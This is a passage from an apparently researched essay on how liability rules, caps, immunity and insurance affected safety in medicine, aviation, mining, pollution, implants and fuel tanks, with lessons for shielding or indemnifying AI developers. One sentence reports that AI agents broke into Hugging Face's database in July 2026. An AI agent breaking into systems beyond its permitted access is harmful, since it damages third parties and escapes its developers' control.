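The patients were mostly young and fit, so few of them came to harm. Frakes and Gruber's online appendix lists the rates per 100 hospital stays: 0.47 deaths within 90 days, 0.84 within a year, about four unplanned readmissions within 30 days, and 1.54 stays with at least one safety incident, such as an avoidable complication of surgery.

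The appendix also gives enough detail to estimate precision roughly. If N hospital stays divide evenly among the four groups in the table, the standard error of a difference-in-differences is 4σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. For safety incidents, σ is 12.0 per 100 and N is about 2.45 million, so the standard error is 0.031 per 100 and the 95% margin of error is about 0.06 per 100, or 4% of the incident rate. For deaths within 90 days, the margin of error is about 7% of the death rate.

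The true margins of error must be wider, because patients in the same hospital resemble one another and the closures moved only some of them. For treatment intensity, one check in the appendix has a standard error about five times what the simple formula gives. If the same were true for safety incidents, immunity could have raised them by nearly 20% without the study detecting it. The lack of measurable harm is therefore evidence against a large decline in safety, but not against a moderate one. The NBER summary also describes the health results as "not dispositive".

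The study also counted deaths for only one year, which is a problem because the biggest cut was in diagnosis. A year is long enough to catch missed heart attacks, which show up within days, but a missed cancer may take years to kill. According to the summary, military doctors are also more likely than others to earn a salary. Doctors who earn a fee for each test have another reason to order it, so immunity might change testing less outside the military.

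### Military claims since 2019

Richard Stayskal, an Army Green Beret, blamed military doctors for failing to tell him about a lung tumour that later became Stage 4 cancer. His campaign led Congress to change the law in December 2019. Active-duty members still cannot sue, but they can file a malpractice claim with their service, according to the military news site Task & Purpose. Under federal regulations (eCFR), the Defense Department decides these claims and pays them.

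Tiron reported in *Soldier Who Led Military Malpractice Fight Gets Claim Denied* that the services had turned down 144 of 202 claims, and that the Army had rejected Stayskal's. *Military Services Approving Roughly 3% of Malpractice Claims from Service Members* (2024) reported that the approval rate was still very low. By then the department had raised its limit on payments for pain and suffering from $600,000 to $750,000 and stopped deducting veterans' disability benefits from them. A lawyer for the claimants complained that appeals examine only whether officials followed the procedure, not whether the medical judgment was right.

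The new process puts very little financial pressure on doctors, since claims seldom succeed and the department pays those that do. It could still change doctors' behaviour if they dislike having their work officially reviewed. Comparing testing before and after the change would help show whether it did, although the pandemic disrupted hospital care almost as soon as the process began.

### Five states that capped damages

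Non-economic damages compensate patients for pain, suffering and loss of enjoyment, rather than for medical bills and lost wages. A cap on them matters most when the victim is a child or a pensioner, who loses little in wages. Texas, for example, capped them at $250,000 in suits against doctors. If a jury there valued a retired woman's suffering at $1 million, the cap would cut that part of her award by three-quarters.

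Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas adopted such caps between 2003 and 2005. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found higher rates of preventable harm in hospitals after the caps. The study measured harm using patient safety indicators, which use hospital billing records to count events such as accidental punctures, reopened wounds and blood clots after surgery.

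An early version of the study, which the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed for Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, compared the five states with 26 that had adopted no cap in those years. It found that a broad range of avoidable injuries rose by 10% to 15%. The decline in safety was gradual, which may explain why it tends not to show up in studies of the first year or two after a reform. In a later version, the share of patients with any such injury rose by 0.16 percentage points, or 1.6 more patients in every 1,000. Injuries to mothers in vaginal deliveries with instruments, such as forceps, rose by about 7%, but injuries to newborns and to mothers in deliveries without instruments did not clearly change.

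Zabinski and Black found no measurable rise in deaths when they pooled data from the states. They suggest that doctors and hospitals made more mistakes after the caps, but that few of the additional mistakes were fatal.

The study covers only five reforming states, so some other change in their hospitals could have produced the pattern, as Zabinski and Black acknowledge. Billing records also miss many injuries. Doctors who fear lawsuits may admit borderline patients as a precaution, then stop doing so after a cap. The average hospital patient would then be sicker, and complications would become more common even if treatment were just as careful. None of this refutes the finding, but a similar result from another group of states would make it much more convincing.

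### Births and the legal standard of care

Economists have studied births more than any other kind of care, with inconsistent results. Currie and MacLeod found in 2008 that caps on non-economic damages increased preventable complications of labour but did not affect newborns' Apgar scores, a quick rating of a baby's condition. In 2013, Iizuka found no such increase in complications from caps.

Currie and MacLeod also found that complications fell after a different reform, which changed the rule of joint and several liability. That rule lets a patient injured by both a doctor and a hospital collect the whole award from either, while the reform makes each pay only for its own share of the fault. Although this limits liability, it can raise the doctor's share if patients had previously collected mainly from the hospital. Currie and MacLeod therefore read the two results as consistent, since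 care improved when the law tied payment more closely to the person at fault. The same reasoning would favour dividing liability for an AI system between the developer and the deployer according to what each controls.

In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2014) looked beyond births to hospital deaths, avoidable admissions and cancer screening. They used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008, and found that caps had little effect on any of these outcomes. At one end of the 95% confidence interval, inpatient death rates were only 2% lower in states without a cap than in states with one. This estimate is considerably more precise than the rough calculation suggests for deaths in the military study.

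They attribute this to how courts define negligence. A court usually asks whether the doctor did what other doctors customarily do, so the profession sets its own standard. A doctor who follows custom is fairly safe from lawsuits with or without a cap on damages, and the law gives her little reason to do better.

To test this, Frakes and Jena used a different legal change, in which many states stopped judging doctors by local customs and adopted a national standard. Quality rose substantially towards the new standard where the switch required better care, but did not fall where the switch permitted worse care. The version published in 2016 reports the same asymmetry. This evidence suggests that the standard of care the law sets affects doctors more than the amount they would pay for failing to meet it.

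### Counting 37 studies

In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed all 37 studies they could find from 1990 to 2019. Most found that greater liability was not associated with better care.

| Outcome | Studies | No sign that liability improved it | Some sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care during births | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths, apart from births | 20 | 15 | 5 |
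| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety incidents and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Even studies that found some sign of deterrence often provide only weak evidence of it. One of the seven studies of births ran 56 statistical tests and found a significant benefit in two, about what chance would produce. Mello and colleagues call Zabinski and Black's study an outlier because most of its tests pointed to deterrence, but they found no obvious weakness in it beyond its narrow focus on caps on damages.

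The count probably understates deterrence. A study that finds no significant effect may be too small to detect one, yet it counts as much as a large study. Many of the studies measured liability by how often patients made successful claims. Bad care leads to more claims, so hospitals with many claims may look unsafe even if the threat of claims is making them safer. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review, adds that doctors often have a poor understanding of the law in their own state. Pooling minor legal reforms with direct measures such as claims and premiums may therefore have biased the review towards finding no effect.

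Frakes also co-wrote the military study and the study with Jena, so the leading statements of the sceptical view have overlapping authors. This makes the results less independent of one another than they appear, though it is no reason to doubt them.

Of the 37 studies, only the military one tested immunity. The others compared more liability with less, so they cannot show what would happen if there were none.

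### Why a cap did more harm than immunity

Complete immunity from lawsuits had no measurable effect on patient safety, while a partial cap on damages seems to have made hospitals more dangerous. If the threat of damages deters unsafe care, immunity should have done more harm than the cap.

Who pays damages may partly explain both results. On a military base, the Treasury pays when a soldier's wife wins a malpractice case, and nobody pays when the soldier is hurt. Immunity spares the doctor the strain of a claim and a mark on her record, but neither she nor her hospital would have paid the damages anyway. Civilian hospitals often insure themselves or pay premiums that rise with their own claims, so a cap on damages reduces what they expect to pay for future injuries. Hospitals also decide how many nurses to employ and how to check for surgical errors. Neither study tested this explanation.

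If that is right, the military study mainly compares immunity with free indemnity, not with ordinary liability. Doctors gave more treatment to the patients who could sue, whereas the accident model predicts equal care because the doctor pays nothing in either case. Lawsuits evidently still put some pressure on doctors when the state pays, although here that pressure led to more tests and no measurable gain in health.

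The two studies may not conflict. The military study could plausibly have missed a 10% to 15% rise in safety incidents. The choice of outcome also matters, because many of the studies in the review looked only at deaths, and Zabinski and Black found that the extra injuries were rarely fatal.

Even before they were shielded from lawsuits, individual doctors had little financial incentive to prevent injuries. Engstrom reports that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and that one in six well-founded claims brings no payment. These figures imply that fewer than two in every 100 victims receive anything. Insurance pays nearly all awards, and Mello and colleagues note that a doctor's premium does not ordinarily rise after a claim, because one doctor has too few claims for an insurer to judge her risk. Many errors are also momentary lapses, which the threat of damages cannot prevent.

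Liability can also change which treatments doctors offer. *What are the health consequences associated with differences in medical malpractice liability*, a study of shoulder fractures in older Americans, builds on a finding that surgeons operated more often in states where they faced less liability. The extra surgery was associated with more successful treatment but also more deaths. The difference between states is in how often surgeons operated, and not necessarily in how carefully they did so.

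### Health centres with federal cover

The federal government also pays for malpractice at many community health centres, the publicly funded clinics that treat more than 30 million mostly low-income Americans. Once the government approves a centre, the law treats its staff as federal employees in malpractice cases. If a nurse at the centre gives a child the wrong dose of a drug, the parents sue the United States before a judge without a jury, and the government pays any award. The centre pays no premium, whereas England's NHS indemnity scheme charges hospitals and has at times given discounts for safety work.

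This indemnity is free but conditional. A centre must reapply every year and show that it checks its clinicians' credentials, reviews past claims and runs programmes to reduce risk. The attorney general can also withdraw cover from an individual clinician who exposes the government to an unreasonably high risk of loss. These conditions resemble the theoretical solution of offering free cover only to firms that have verifiably taken precautions, though officials cannot verify some precautions, such as how carefully a nurse reads a label.

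In 2012, Goldman and colleagues compared such centres with private practices and found that the centres did at least as well on 17 of 18 measures of outpatient care quality. This is evidence against a dramatic fall in standards. But the centres depend on federal grants and have to report on their quality, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the indemnity. A better test would be to compare centres' safety records before and after they gained federal cover, using centres that gained it at different dates.

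### From doctors to AI firms

Most of this research concerns people who meet their patients, hold a personal licence and belong to a profession with long-established standards. An AI developer usually has none of these restraints. It also decides deliberately how much to spend on testing, so fewer of its failures will be momentary lapses. If it carries its own risk, a liability shield would save it money directly, as a damages cap does for a self-insured hospital. The weak effects of shielding doctors are therefore a poor basis for predicting that shielded developers would stay careful.

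Mello and colleagues argue that the financial threat of liability is stronger for organisations than for doctors, because patients sue organisations more often and organisations' premiums reflect their record. They recommend moving liability from individual doctors to the institutions that employ them. AI firms are also organisations, so the increase in hospital injuries after damages caps is more relevant to them than the military result, though the evidence for that increase comes from five states.

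Even so, organisations do not always respond strongly to liability. Nursing homes, many of which operate for profit, are closer still to ordinary firms. In one study from the review, a home's own claims record had no significant link with nine measures of quality. In another, more frequent claims were associated with a 2.4% higher share of registered nurses' hours in total staffing, but not with improvement on two other measures. People harmed by AI may sue as rarely as injured patients do, in which case shielding developers from lawsuits would also remove little deterrence.

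The finding that probably applies best to AI is that doctors responded to a higher legal standard. AI has few settled customs that a court could adopt as a standard, so a legislature or regulator would have to write one. Frakes and Gruber propose a similar approach for medicine, a "safe harbor" that protects doctors who follow official guidelines. They warn that guidelines based on prevailing practice would preserve the unnecessary tests that doctors already order. The more likely danger in AI is that a standard based on current practice could protect a whole industry that tests too little.

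## Accidents, pollution and innovation after firms' liability was cut

In 1994 Congress stopped the owners and pilots of small aircraft from suing the manufacturer once a plane was 18 years old. Planes past that age then had about 11% fewer accidents than they otherwise would have. Cutting manufacturers' liability seems to have made their planes safer, the opposite of what critics of AI liability shields expect.

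Three other changes in American law help explain when this can happen. One gave coal miners compensation without proof of fault, another protected parent companies from their subsidiaries' pollution bills, and the third exempted suppliers of medical implant materials from liability. Only the pollution ruling left a public fund to pay what companies no longer owed. Congress spent nothing in the aircraft and implant cases, and the losses stayed with victims or with other companies they could sue. Mine owners paid more than before. Most of this evidence therefore concerns how people behave when a company bears more or less of a loss, and only a little concerns losses the state takes over.

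### Old planes and careful pilots

Before 1994, people could sue an aircraft maker over any plane it had ever built, and the average small plane in use was more than 24 years old. Cessna stopped making small planes because of these lawsuits. Pilots' associations feared for the industry and lobbied for the General Aviation Revitalization Act, although it took away their members' right to sue. The Act covers aircraft with fewer than 20 seats.

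The 18-year limit gave Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, an unusually clean test of how owners respond to a change in liability. Normally such a change affects the maker and the user at once, which makes their responses hard to tell apart. But a maker can do very little about the design of a plane it delivered 18 years ago, so when the right to sue expires, only the owner's incentives change.

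In their model, the owner weighs precautions as the firm does in the accident model, but he bears only (1 − s)L, where L is the whole loss and s is the share the maker pays. Suppose a better inspection costs $6,000 and prevents $10,000 of expected losses. If the maker pays 60% of those losses, the owner saves only $4,000 and skips the inspection. Once the plane turns 18, he saves the full $10,000 and pays for the inspection.

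A longer working-paper version, Helland and Tabarrok (2008), makes two comparisons. The first compares the change in accidents after 1994 among planes over 18 years old with the change among younger planes. It finds that the Act reduced the yearly chance of an accident by 11.2%, or about 84 accidents per 100,000 planes. The second follows planes that turned 18 after the Act passed, and finds a fall of 11.6%. When the analysis treats the law as if it had passed in 1987, the effect disappears. The published estimate is slightly larger, at 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

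Owners retired old planes sooner and flew them much less at night, when crashes are more often fatal. To study other precautions, Helland and Tabarrok had to rely on accident reports, which describe only planes that had crashed. They focused on accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, because such accidents should happen to careful and careless pilots alike. In these accidents, pilots of planes not covered by manufacturer liability were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the plane inspected within the past year.

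The main doubt is whether serious accidents fell. When Helland and Tabarrok separated minor accidents from those that badly damaged or destroyed the plane, only the minor ones declined, and by nearly 100%, which is implausible. They put little weight on this result because the numbers are small. But their estimate that the Act saved 58 lives a year assumes that fatal accidents fell in line with the rest, which the breakdown doesn't support. The study also counts accidents per plane, not per hour flown, so part of the improvement came from less flying.

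### Coal miners after workers' compensation

Workers' compensation is a test of the same idea in reverse, because it gave potential victims more protection. Between 1911 and 1920 most American states stopped requiring injured workers to prove negligence and made employers or their insurers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. Previously, an employer could defeat a claim by showing that a fellow worker had caused the accident, that the danger was a normal part of the job, or that the victim had been careless. After the change, more injured workers received money, and the average payment to the families of those killed went up.

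Price Fishback's *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* (1987) compared coal-mining states that changed their laws at different times, and found that fatal accident rates rose after the switch to workers' compensation. If only employers' care mattered, the rates should have fallen.

In his account, miners dug in separate underground rooms, far from any foreman, and mine owners usually paid them by the ton. A miner who stopped to prop up the roof lost time he could have spent digging coal. Compensation reduced what his family would lose if the roof fell, so he had slightly less reason to stop. The mine owner now had more reason to prevent accidents, but supervising scattered men was expensive, and paying the extra claims could be cheaper.

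The argument requires only small changes in how quickly men worked, repeated over many shifts, not that anyone would risk death because his widow would receive a payment. Evidence from factories, where foremen could watch the workers and the employer controlled the machines, also supports it. The economist James Chelius found that deaths from machinery fell there after states adopted workers' compensation.

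States chose when to change their laws, though, and mining was also changing as machines spread and wartime demand rose. Safety regulation varied too. Fishback later found that large coal companies limited the scope of mining laws, weakened their enforcement and pressed for rules that fell more heavily on workers than on managers. A rise in deaths after a state adopted compensation could therefore partly reflect weak regulation.

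### Whether people harmed by AI could protect themselves

Pilots could respond to the 1994 Act because they knew how old their plane was, could decide not to fly on a given night, and would be on board if it crashed. Some AI users are in a similar position. A programmer who lets an AI agent work on her files can keep backups and limit what the agent may delete. A company can require a person to approve every payment an agent makes. If the developer were liable for all such losses, these users would have less reason to take these precautions.

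The patient in the triage example has no such options. The hospital could check the ranking for her, but it doesn't suffer the heart damage. Hospitals might be more careful if the law shielded the developer but left them liable. If it shielded hospitals too, nobody would have both control and personal risk, as the pilot does.

Victims of cyberattacks fall in between. Hugging Face, whose database OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, can improve its own security, like any online company. But thousands of potential targets would each have to pay for defences, whereas one developer might prevent the attack by containing its agents properly.

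Congress seems to have recognised this difference when it wrote the aircraft law. The Act kept the right to sue for people who were not on board, such as someone hit by a falling plane, and for patients on emergency medical flights. These people could not have protected themselves by flying more carefully. The RISE Act would do nearly the opposite by ending a patient's claim against the developer when her doctor relied on the tool.

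The other difference is that an AI developer can keep changing its model after sale, while a 1975 Cessna remains much the same plane for decades. Ending liability for models already in use would weaken the incentive to fix them. Helland and Tabarrok warn against generalising from aviation, because it is heavily regulated and pilots have a great deal of safety information. Few buyers of AI systems have comparable information.

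### Parent companies and toxic waste

Pollution is a better test of harm to outsiders, because people who live near a chemical plant can do little about what it buries. The US Superfund law of 1980 makes the owners and operators of a toxic site pay to clean it up. If they cannot pay, or the government cannot find them, a public trust fund pays. Taxes on firms that used hazardous substances originally financed the fund, and the Treasury later took over.

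Many plants belong to subsidiaries, and an average cleanup costs $43 million. If a subsidiary has only $10 million in assets, its parent company or the public must cover the remaining $33 million. Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when the parent had to pay. Courts in seven of the eleven numbered circuits could hold a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or, in some circuits, if it merely had the power to control it. The other four generally required an abuse of the corporate form, such as fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. A parent now pays only if it operated the polluting plant itself or abused the corporate form.

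Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, report that plants' toxic releases into the ground rose by 5% to 9% in the seven circuits where parent companies gained protection. They compared these plants with plants in the other four circuits, using records from 1994 to 2003. Their main tests also compare plants with others owned by the same parent and with others that release the same chemical. Releases did not increase at independent plants, which had no parent to protect.

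Neither production nor employment changed measurably, but companies made fewer of the equipment and process changes that reduce waste. Averaged over the years before and after the ruling, plants reported such a change for about 5% of the chemicals they released in a given year. Akey and Appel estimate that the ruling lowered this figure by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points, or 16% to 35%. They found no change in cheaper measures such as better record-keeping and maintenance schedules. In the terms used for AI developers, companies took less care while their activity level stayed the same.

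The effect came mainly from subsidiaries with poor credit scores. This fits the judgment-proof problem, because a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary cannot pay. Investors also seem to have valued the protection. Shares in the most affected parents rose about 1% around the time the Court heard the case, though they did not move when it announced its decision.

The evidence that pollution rose is weaker than the evidence that prevention fell. About 85% of the records show no ground pollution. Zero has no logarithm, so Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logs. On this scale, a plant that goes from nothing to 10 pounds counts for more than three times as much as a plant that goes from 100,000 pounds to 200,000. The reported 5% to 9% rise is relative to the average logarithm, not the average number of pounds.

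Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, reran one of the main tests on the same data with Poisson regression, which can handle zeros directly. The estimated effect changed sign, from 0.047 to −0.050. But the new estimate is very imprecise (standard error 0.138). It is compatible with anything from a fall in pollution of about 27% to a rise of about 25%, so it does not show that pollution fell. Capponi and Qu (2025), in *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance*, agree that log-based estimates of this kind should not be read as percentages, but show that Poisson regression can also be far from the best choice when data contain many zeros. They did not test the pollution data.

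This dispute does not affect the result on prevention, because that measure records only whether a plant made a change and involves no logarithm. That result is open to a different objection, which is that plants in the affected circuits were already making more such changes before 1998. Broader liability may have been the reason, but if the plants were finishing a busy round of upgrades, some decline would have followed anyway. Even so, this is probably the best evidence in the four cases that protected companies spend less on preventing harm to strangers.

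The effect occurred even though a separate federal law already controlled how working plants stored and disposed of toxic waste and let the government order them to clean up.

### Implants and their suppliers

The strongest evidence that liability can stop useful products comes from medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and could afford to pay. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. Suppliers soon began refusing to sell materials for other implants, including those that had caused no trouble.

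Refusing to sell to implant makers made sense for suppliers. Suppose a chemical company earns $200,000 a year selling polymer to implant makers and hundreds of millions selling it to everyone else. Defending a single lawsuit could cost the company years of profit from its implant business, so it stops supplying the implant makers. It loses little revenue, but they lose a material they can't do without.

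Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation*, measured the damage to innovation by counting patents. They compared implants with other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, excluding jaw and breast implants because the scandals could have directly reduced demand for them. In an earlier version of the paper, Galasso and Luo (2019) estimated that implant patents fell 36% after 1990. American firms' patents fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. Regulatory approvals of new implants also fell, but the suppliers' own patenting did not.

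In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant. Patients could still sue the implant maker. Patenting recovered gradually, starting four or five years later. Galasso and Luo call their analysis of the recovery illustrative, and the delay leaves room for other causes. The evidence that liability discouraged innovation, which comes from the fall in patenting after 1990, is much stronger than the evidence that the exemption revived it.

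The study counts patents and approvals, not injuries, so it cannot show whether the missing implants would have helped patients or harmed them. Vitek's jaw joint, for example, was an innovation that patients would have been better off without. Galasso and Luo estimate that the loss of these devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't subtract any benefit from fewer failures.

Other studies find that liability can encourage innovation, because companies invest in safer designs to avoid lawsuits. In 1993, Viscusi and Moore found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs tended to spend more on research. In 2017, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patents fell in states that had reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, presumably because doctors had less use for devices that prevent injuries.

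Newer work suggests the harm is more limited. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied lawsuits against leading medical device companies. After a suit, the defendant and its competitors launched fewer new products in the same category, but launches in other categories did not fall, and the study found no slowdown in patenting. The implant collapse may have been an unusual case in which frightened suppliers spread the damage to unrelated products.

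Small aircraft offer some evidence on safety that the implant study lacks. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that makers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They conclude that this cut sales of new planes by 90%, left pilots flying older ones, and so raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. But attributing the whole fall in sales to liability is questionable, since the early 1980s also brought a deep recession and high interest rates.

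Galasso and Luo suggest that AI could repeat the implant problem, because a few large suppliers serve many small firms that would go bankrupt if sued. A developer of a general-purpose model might refuse to license it for medical use if patients could sue only the developer whenever a medical start-up failed. This is a serious argument for limiting some suppliers' liability, but it doesn't easily extend to model developers. DuPont sold a raw material and did not design the joint, whereas a model developer decides much of how the finished product will behave. The 1998 exemption would be a closer precedent for protecting a company that supplies chips or rents out computing power.

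### Which cases resemble state cover of AI

The four cases differ in ways that matter for AI, and the safety results largely follow from who could still prevent the harm.

| Case | Who could prevent the harm | Who bears the loss after the change | Was a regulator watching? | Could victims respond? | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older small aircraft | Owners and pilots, since the design was fixed | Owners, pilots and their families | Yes, closely | Yes, by flying less and more carefully | About 11% to 14% fewer accidents |
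| Coal mines | Miners and mine owners | Employers and their insurers, more than before | Yes, but large companies weakened enforcement | Yes, and they probably took less care | More deaths |
| Toxic waste | The company | The subsidiary, then the public fund | Yes, at working plants | Hardly | Less prevention; the rise in pollution is disputed |
| Implant materials | Mainly the implant maker | The implant maker or the patient | Yes, through device approval | Hardly | Not measured |

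An AI system that harms its own expert user looks most like the aircraft case. Most of the harms that worry legislators are closer to the pollution case, because the developer controls the important precautions and the victims are outsiders. Pollution is also the only one of the four cases with a public payer. But the ruling protected only the parent company, and the government could still pursue the subsidiary for cleanup costs, up to everything it had. A free state indemnity would protect the AI developer itself from the first dollar of liability, so care could well fall by more than Akey and Appel found.

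## How premiums, deductibles and inspections changed accident rates

In July 1995 Michigan stopped covering petrol stations for leaks from their underground tanks, and station owners had to buy private insurance instead. Illinois kept its state fund. Over the next eight years leaks fell in both states, but further in Michigan. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) estimates the difference at more than 20% of Michigan's earlier leak rate, or over 3,000 leaks. Owners in both states had cover throughout, but its price and terms differed. A government would also have to set a price and terms if it decided to cover AI firms.

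### A flat fee and a risk-based premium

Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they can pay to clean up a leak and compensate the people it harms. Many petrol stations are small businesses, and a bad leak can easily cost more than the station is worth. Owners protested that private insurance was scarce and expensive, so many states set up funds for them. A typical fund charged $100 a tank per year and got the rest of its money from a fuel tax of about one cent a gallon. The fee was the same for a new double-walled tank as for a bare steel one that had been rusting for 30 years.

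By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to keep its fund going, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims. Private insurers charged very different prices for different tanks. In 2004, one large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and added 10% to 20% after a leak. Insurers could set prices this precisely because most leaks come from corrosion, and the risk of corrosion depends on easily checked facts such as a tank's age and material.

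Suppose the owner of a Michigan station with three single-walled, 25-year-old tanks is deciding whether to replace them now or next year. Based on figures from Yin and colleagues, replacing them now saves about $3,300 on this year's premium, while spending the money a year early costs about $2,700, so the owner replaces them now. An owner in Illinois with the same tanks would do better to wait, because replacing them would save nothing on the fee.

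The table gives reported leaks per year for every 100 facilities, including those that closed during the period. Indiana, like Illinois, kept its fund.

| State | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because new federal technical standards took effect during the 1990s. Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. At an average of $125,000 each, the avoided leaks would have cost about $400 million to clean up.

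### Which tanks disappeared

Between 1990 and 2003, the share of stations still in use fell by about the same amount in Michigan (56 percentage points) as in Illinois (57). But the Michigan stations that closed had leaked far more often than the Illinois stations that closed, which accounts for about half of Michigan's extra improvement.

The other half came from stations that stayed open throughout. Their leak rate fell from 8.08 to 3.51 per 100 in Michigan and from 6.27 to 3.72 in Illinois. The Michigan stations cut their average number of tanks from 3.6 to 3.1, while the number in Illinois hardly changed. Tanks more than 20 years old became 31% more common at the Illinois stations but not at the Michigan ones. Nobody collected records of maintenance or spending on corrosion equipment, so owners may also have taken precautions that Yin and colleagues could not measure.

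### Other explanations for the fall in leaks

Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same proportion as Illinois's, it would have ended at 3.5 per 100 facilities. The actual rate of 2.56 was 27% below that, so the higher starting point alone does not explain the result.

Private insurance might also have led owners to hide leaks to keep their premiums from rising. Yin and colleagues doubt that many did, because the fine for not reporting a suspected leak was $11,000 a day, inspectors checked the ground whenever an owner removed a tank, and buyers normally tested a site before paying for it.

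A rush to report leaks before the state fund closed is harder to dismiss as an explanation. In 1992 the fund's administrator told owners it would stop taking claims after 90 days, according to the Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board (2013), a panel that Michigan later set up to design a new programme. The state reversed that decision, then closed the fund for good in June 1995. Owners who suspected an old leak had good reason to look for it and report it while the state would still pay, which would have raised the count before the change and lowered it afterwards. Yin and colleagues leave 1995 out of their averages, but the first warning came three years earlier. But the effect of a rush should fade after a year or two, and Michigan's leak rate stayed below Illinois's in most years up to 2003.

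Michigan changed other laws at about the same time. According to the advisory board, amendments in 1995 and 1996 made owners liable only if they had caused the contamination, and allowed less thorough clean-ups where the risk was low. Both changes probably made leaks cheaper for owners, so any effect they had on prevention should have been to weaken it. They may therefore have hidden part of the effect of insurance.

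The most serious limitation is that only one of the three states, Michigan, switched. The published margins of error allow for mistakes in the records, but not for an unknown event that affected every station in Michigan at once. Nine more states later closed their funds, and Yin and colleagues say repeating the study there would be the best test of their result.

Risk-based pricing also cannot be credited with the whole effect, because owners lost a subsidy and acquired new terms on the same day. Even a flat premium of $1,000 would have persuaded some owners to remove a tank they seldom used. Insurers could also refuse cover. In 1997, one insurer declined to cover a set of bare steel tanks from 1975 with no corrosion protection, and two others quoted $3,800 and $5,610, compared with $825 and $1,320 for new fibreglass tanks. Still, Michigan owners got rid of the kind of tank that was most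 expensive to insure, as one would expect if price caused much of the effect.

The tank owners were also the sort of firm that tends to avoid other penalties. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) point out in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that a small firm can escape a fine after an accident by declaring bankruptcy. However, it has to pay its insurance premium before any accident happens.

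### Michigan's return to a state fund

Private insurance may leave some leaks without money for cleanup, which the leak counts do not measure. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2014) examined 25 tank policies and found that 22 excluded losses caused by breaking environmental law. These exclusions give owners a reason to follow the rules, but if an owner breaks them, the insurer may refuse to pay and petrol may stay in the groundwater. In a Michigan survey that the agency cites, ten owners said their insurer had paid a claim in full, seven said it had paid nothing and three said it had refused part. Only 62 of 556 owners returned the survey, so these figures are a poor guide to how often insurers refuse. EPA also reports that some owners of tanks over 30 years old struggle to find insurance. If insurers refuse these owners, the worst tanks may go out of use, or they may stay in the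 ground uninsured.

The advisory board, which included several members from the fuel industry, concluded that private insurance was not the best way to protect the public reliably, and Michigan created a new state fund at the end of 2014. Its terms are stricter than those the old state funds usually had. The owner had to pay the first $50,000 of each clean-up (Michigan Legislature, *Underground Storage Tanks*, 2015). Owners with fewer than eight tanks could reduce this to $15,000 by paying $500 per tank each year. The fund does not cover leaks caused by deliberately breaking the law or leaks the owner failed to report within 24 hours.

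The deductible did not stay at that level for long. GGTM Law's *Michigan Underground Storage Tank Cleanup Fund Amended* (2017) reports that the state retroactively lowered it in December 2016. A retroactive cut cannot make anyone more careful about leaks that have already happened, but owners learn from it that the legislature may relax the terms if they complain. The $500 fee also does not vary with the tank's condition. Maine kept its fee uniform but rewarded safer equipment by setting each owner's deductible according to how well the tank met standards for design and leak monitoring.

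### Injuries at work

Workers' compensation is a much larger test of risk-based premiums. Most American employers insure against these claims, and a large employer's premium goes up when its workers get hurt. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 survey of workers with new federal data on fatal injuries. They estimated that without workers' compensation the death rate would be more than 20% higher.

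Fishback had found the opposite in early coal mines. Both findings could be right, since modern employers control their workplaces far more closely than mine owners did. Every state had a compensation programme by 1982, so the 20% figure is an extrapolation from differences between more and less generous programmes to having no programme at all. It deserves less confidence than a direct comparison of states with and without a programme would.

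Insurers base a firm's premium on its own losses only to the extent that those losses say something reliable about its risk. In simplified form, they multiply the standard premium for the industry by

M = Z × (A / E) + (1 − Z)

where A is the firm's actual losses over the past few years, E is what a typical firm of its size and industry would have lost, and Z is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows with the size of the firm. Suppose Z is 0.9 for a large manufacturer and 0.1 for a small workshop. If each halves its losses, the manufacturer's premium falls by 45% and the workshop's by only 5%.

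For catastrophic harm, even a very large AI developer would resemble the workshop. It could be careless for ten years without causing a catastrophe, so an insurer could learn almost nothing from its clean record. The insurer would have to base the premium on the precautions it could observe, as the tank insurers did. Experience rating is more useful for frequent, smaller harms such as wrong medical rankings or deleted files.

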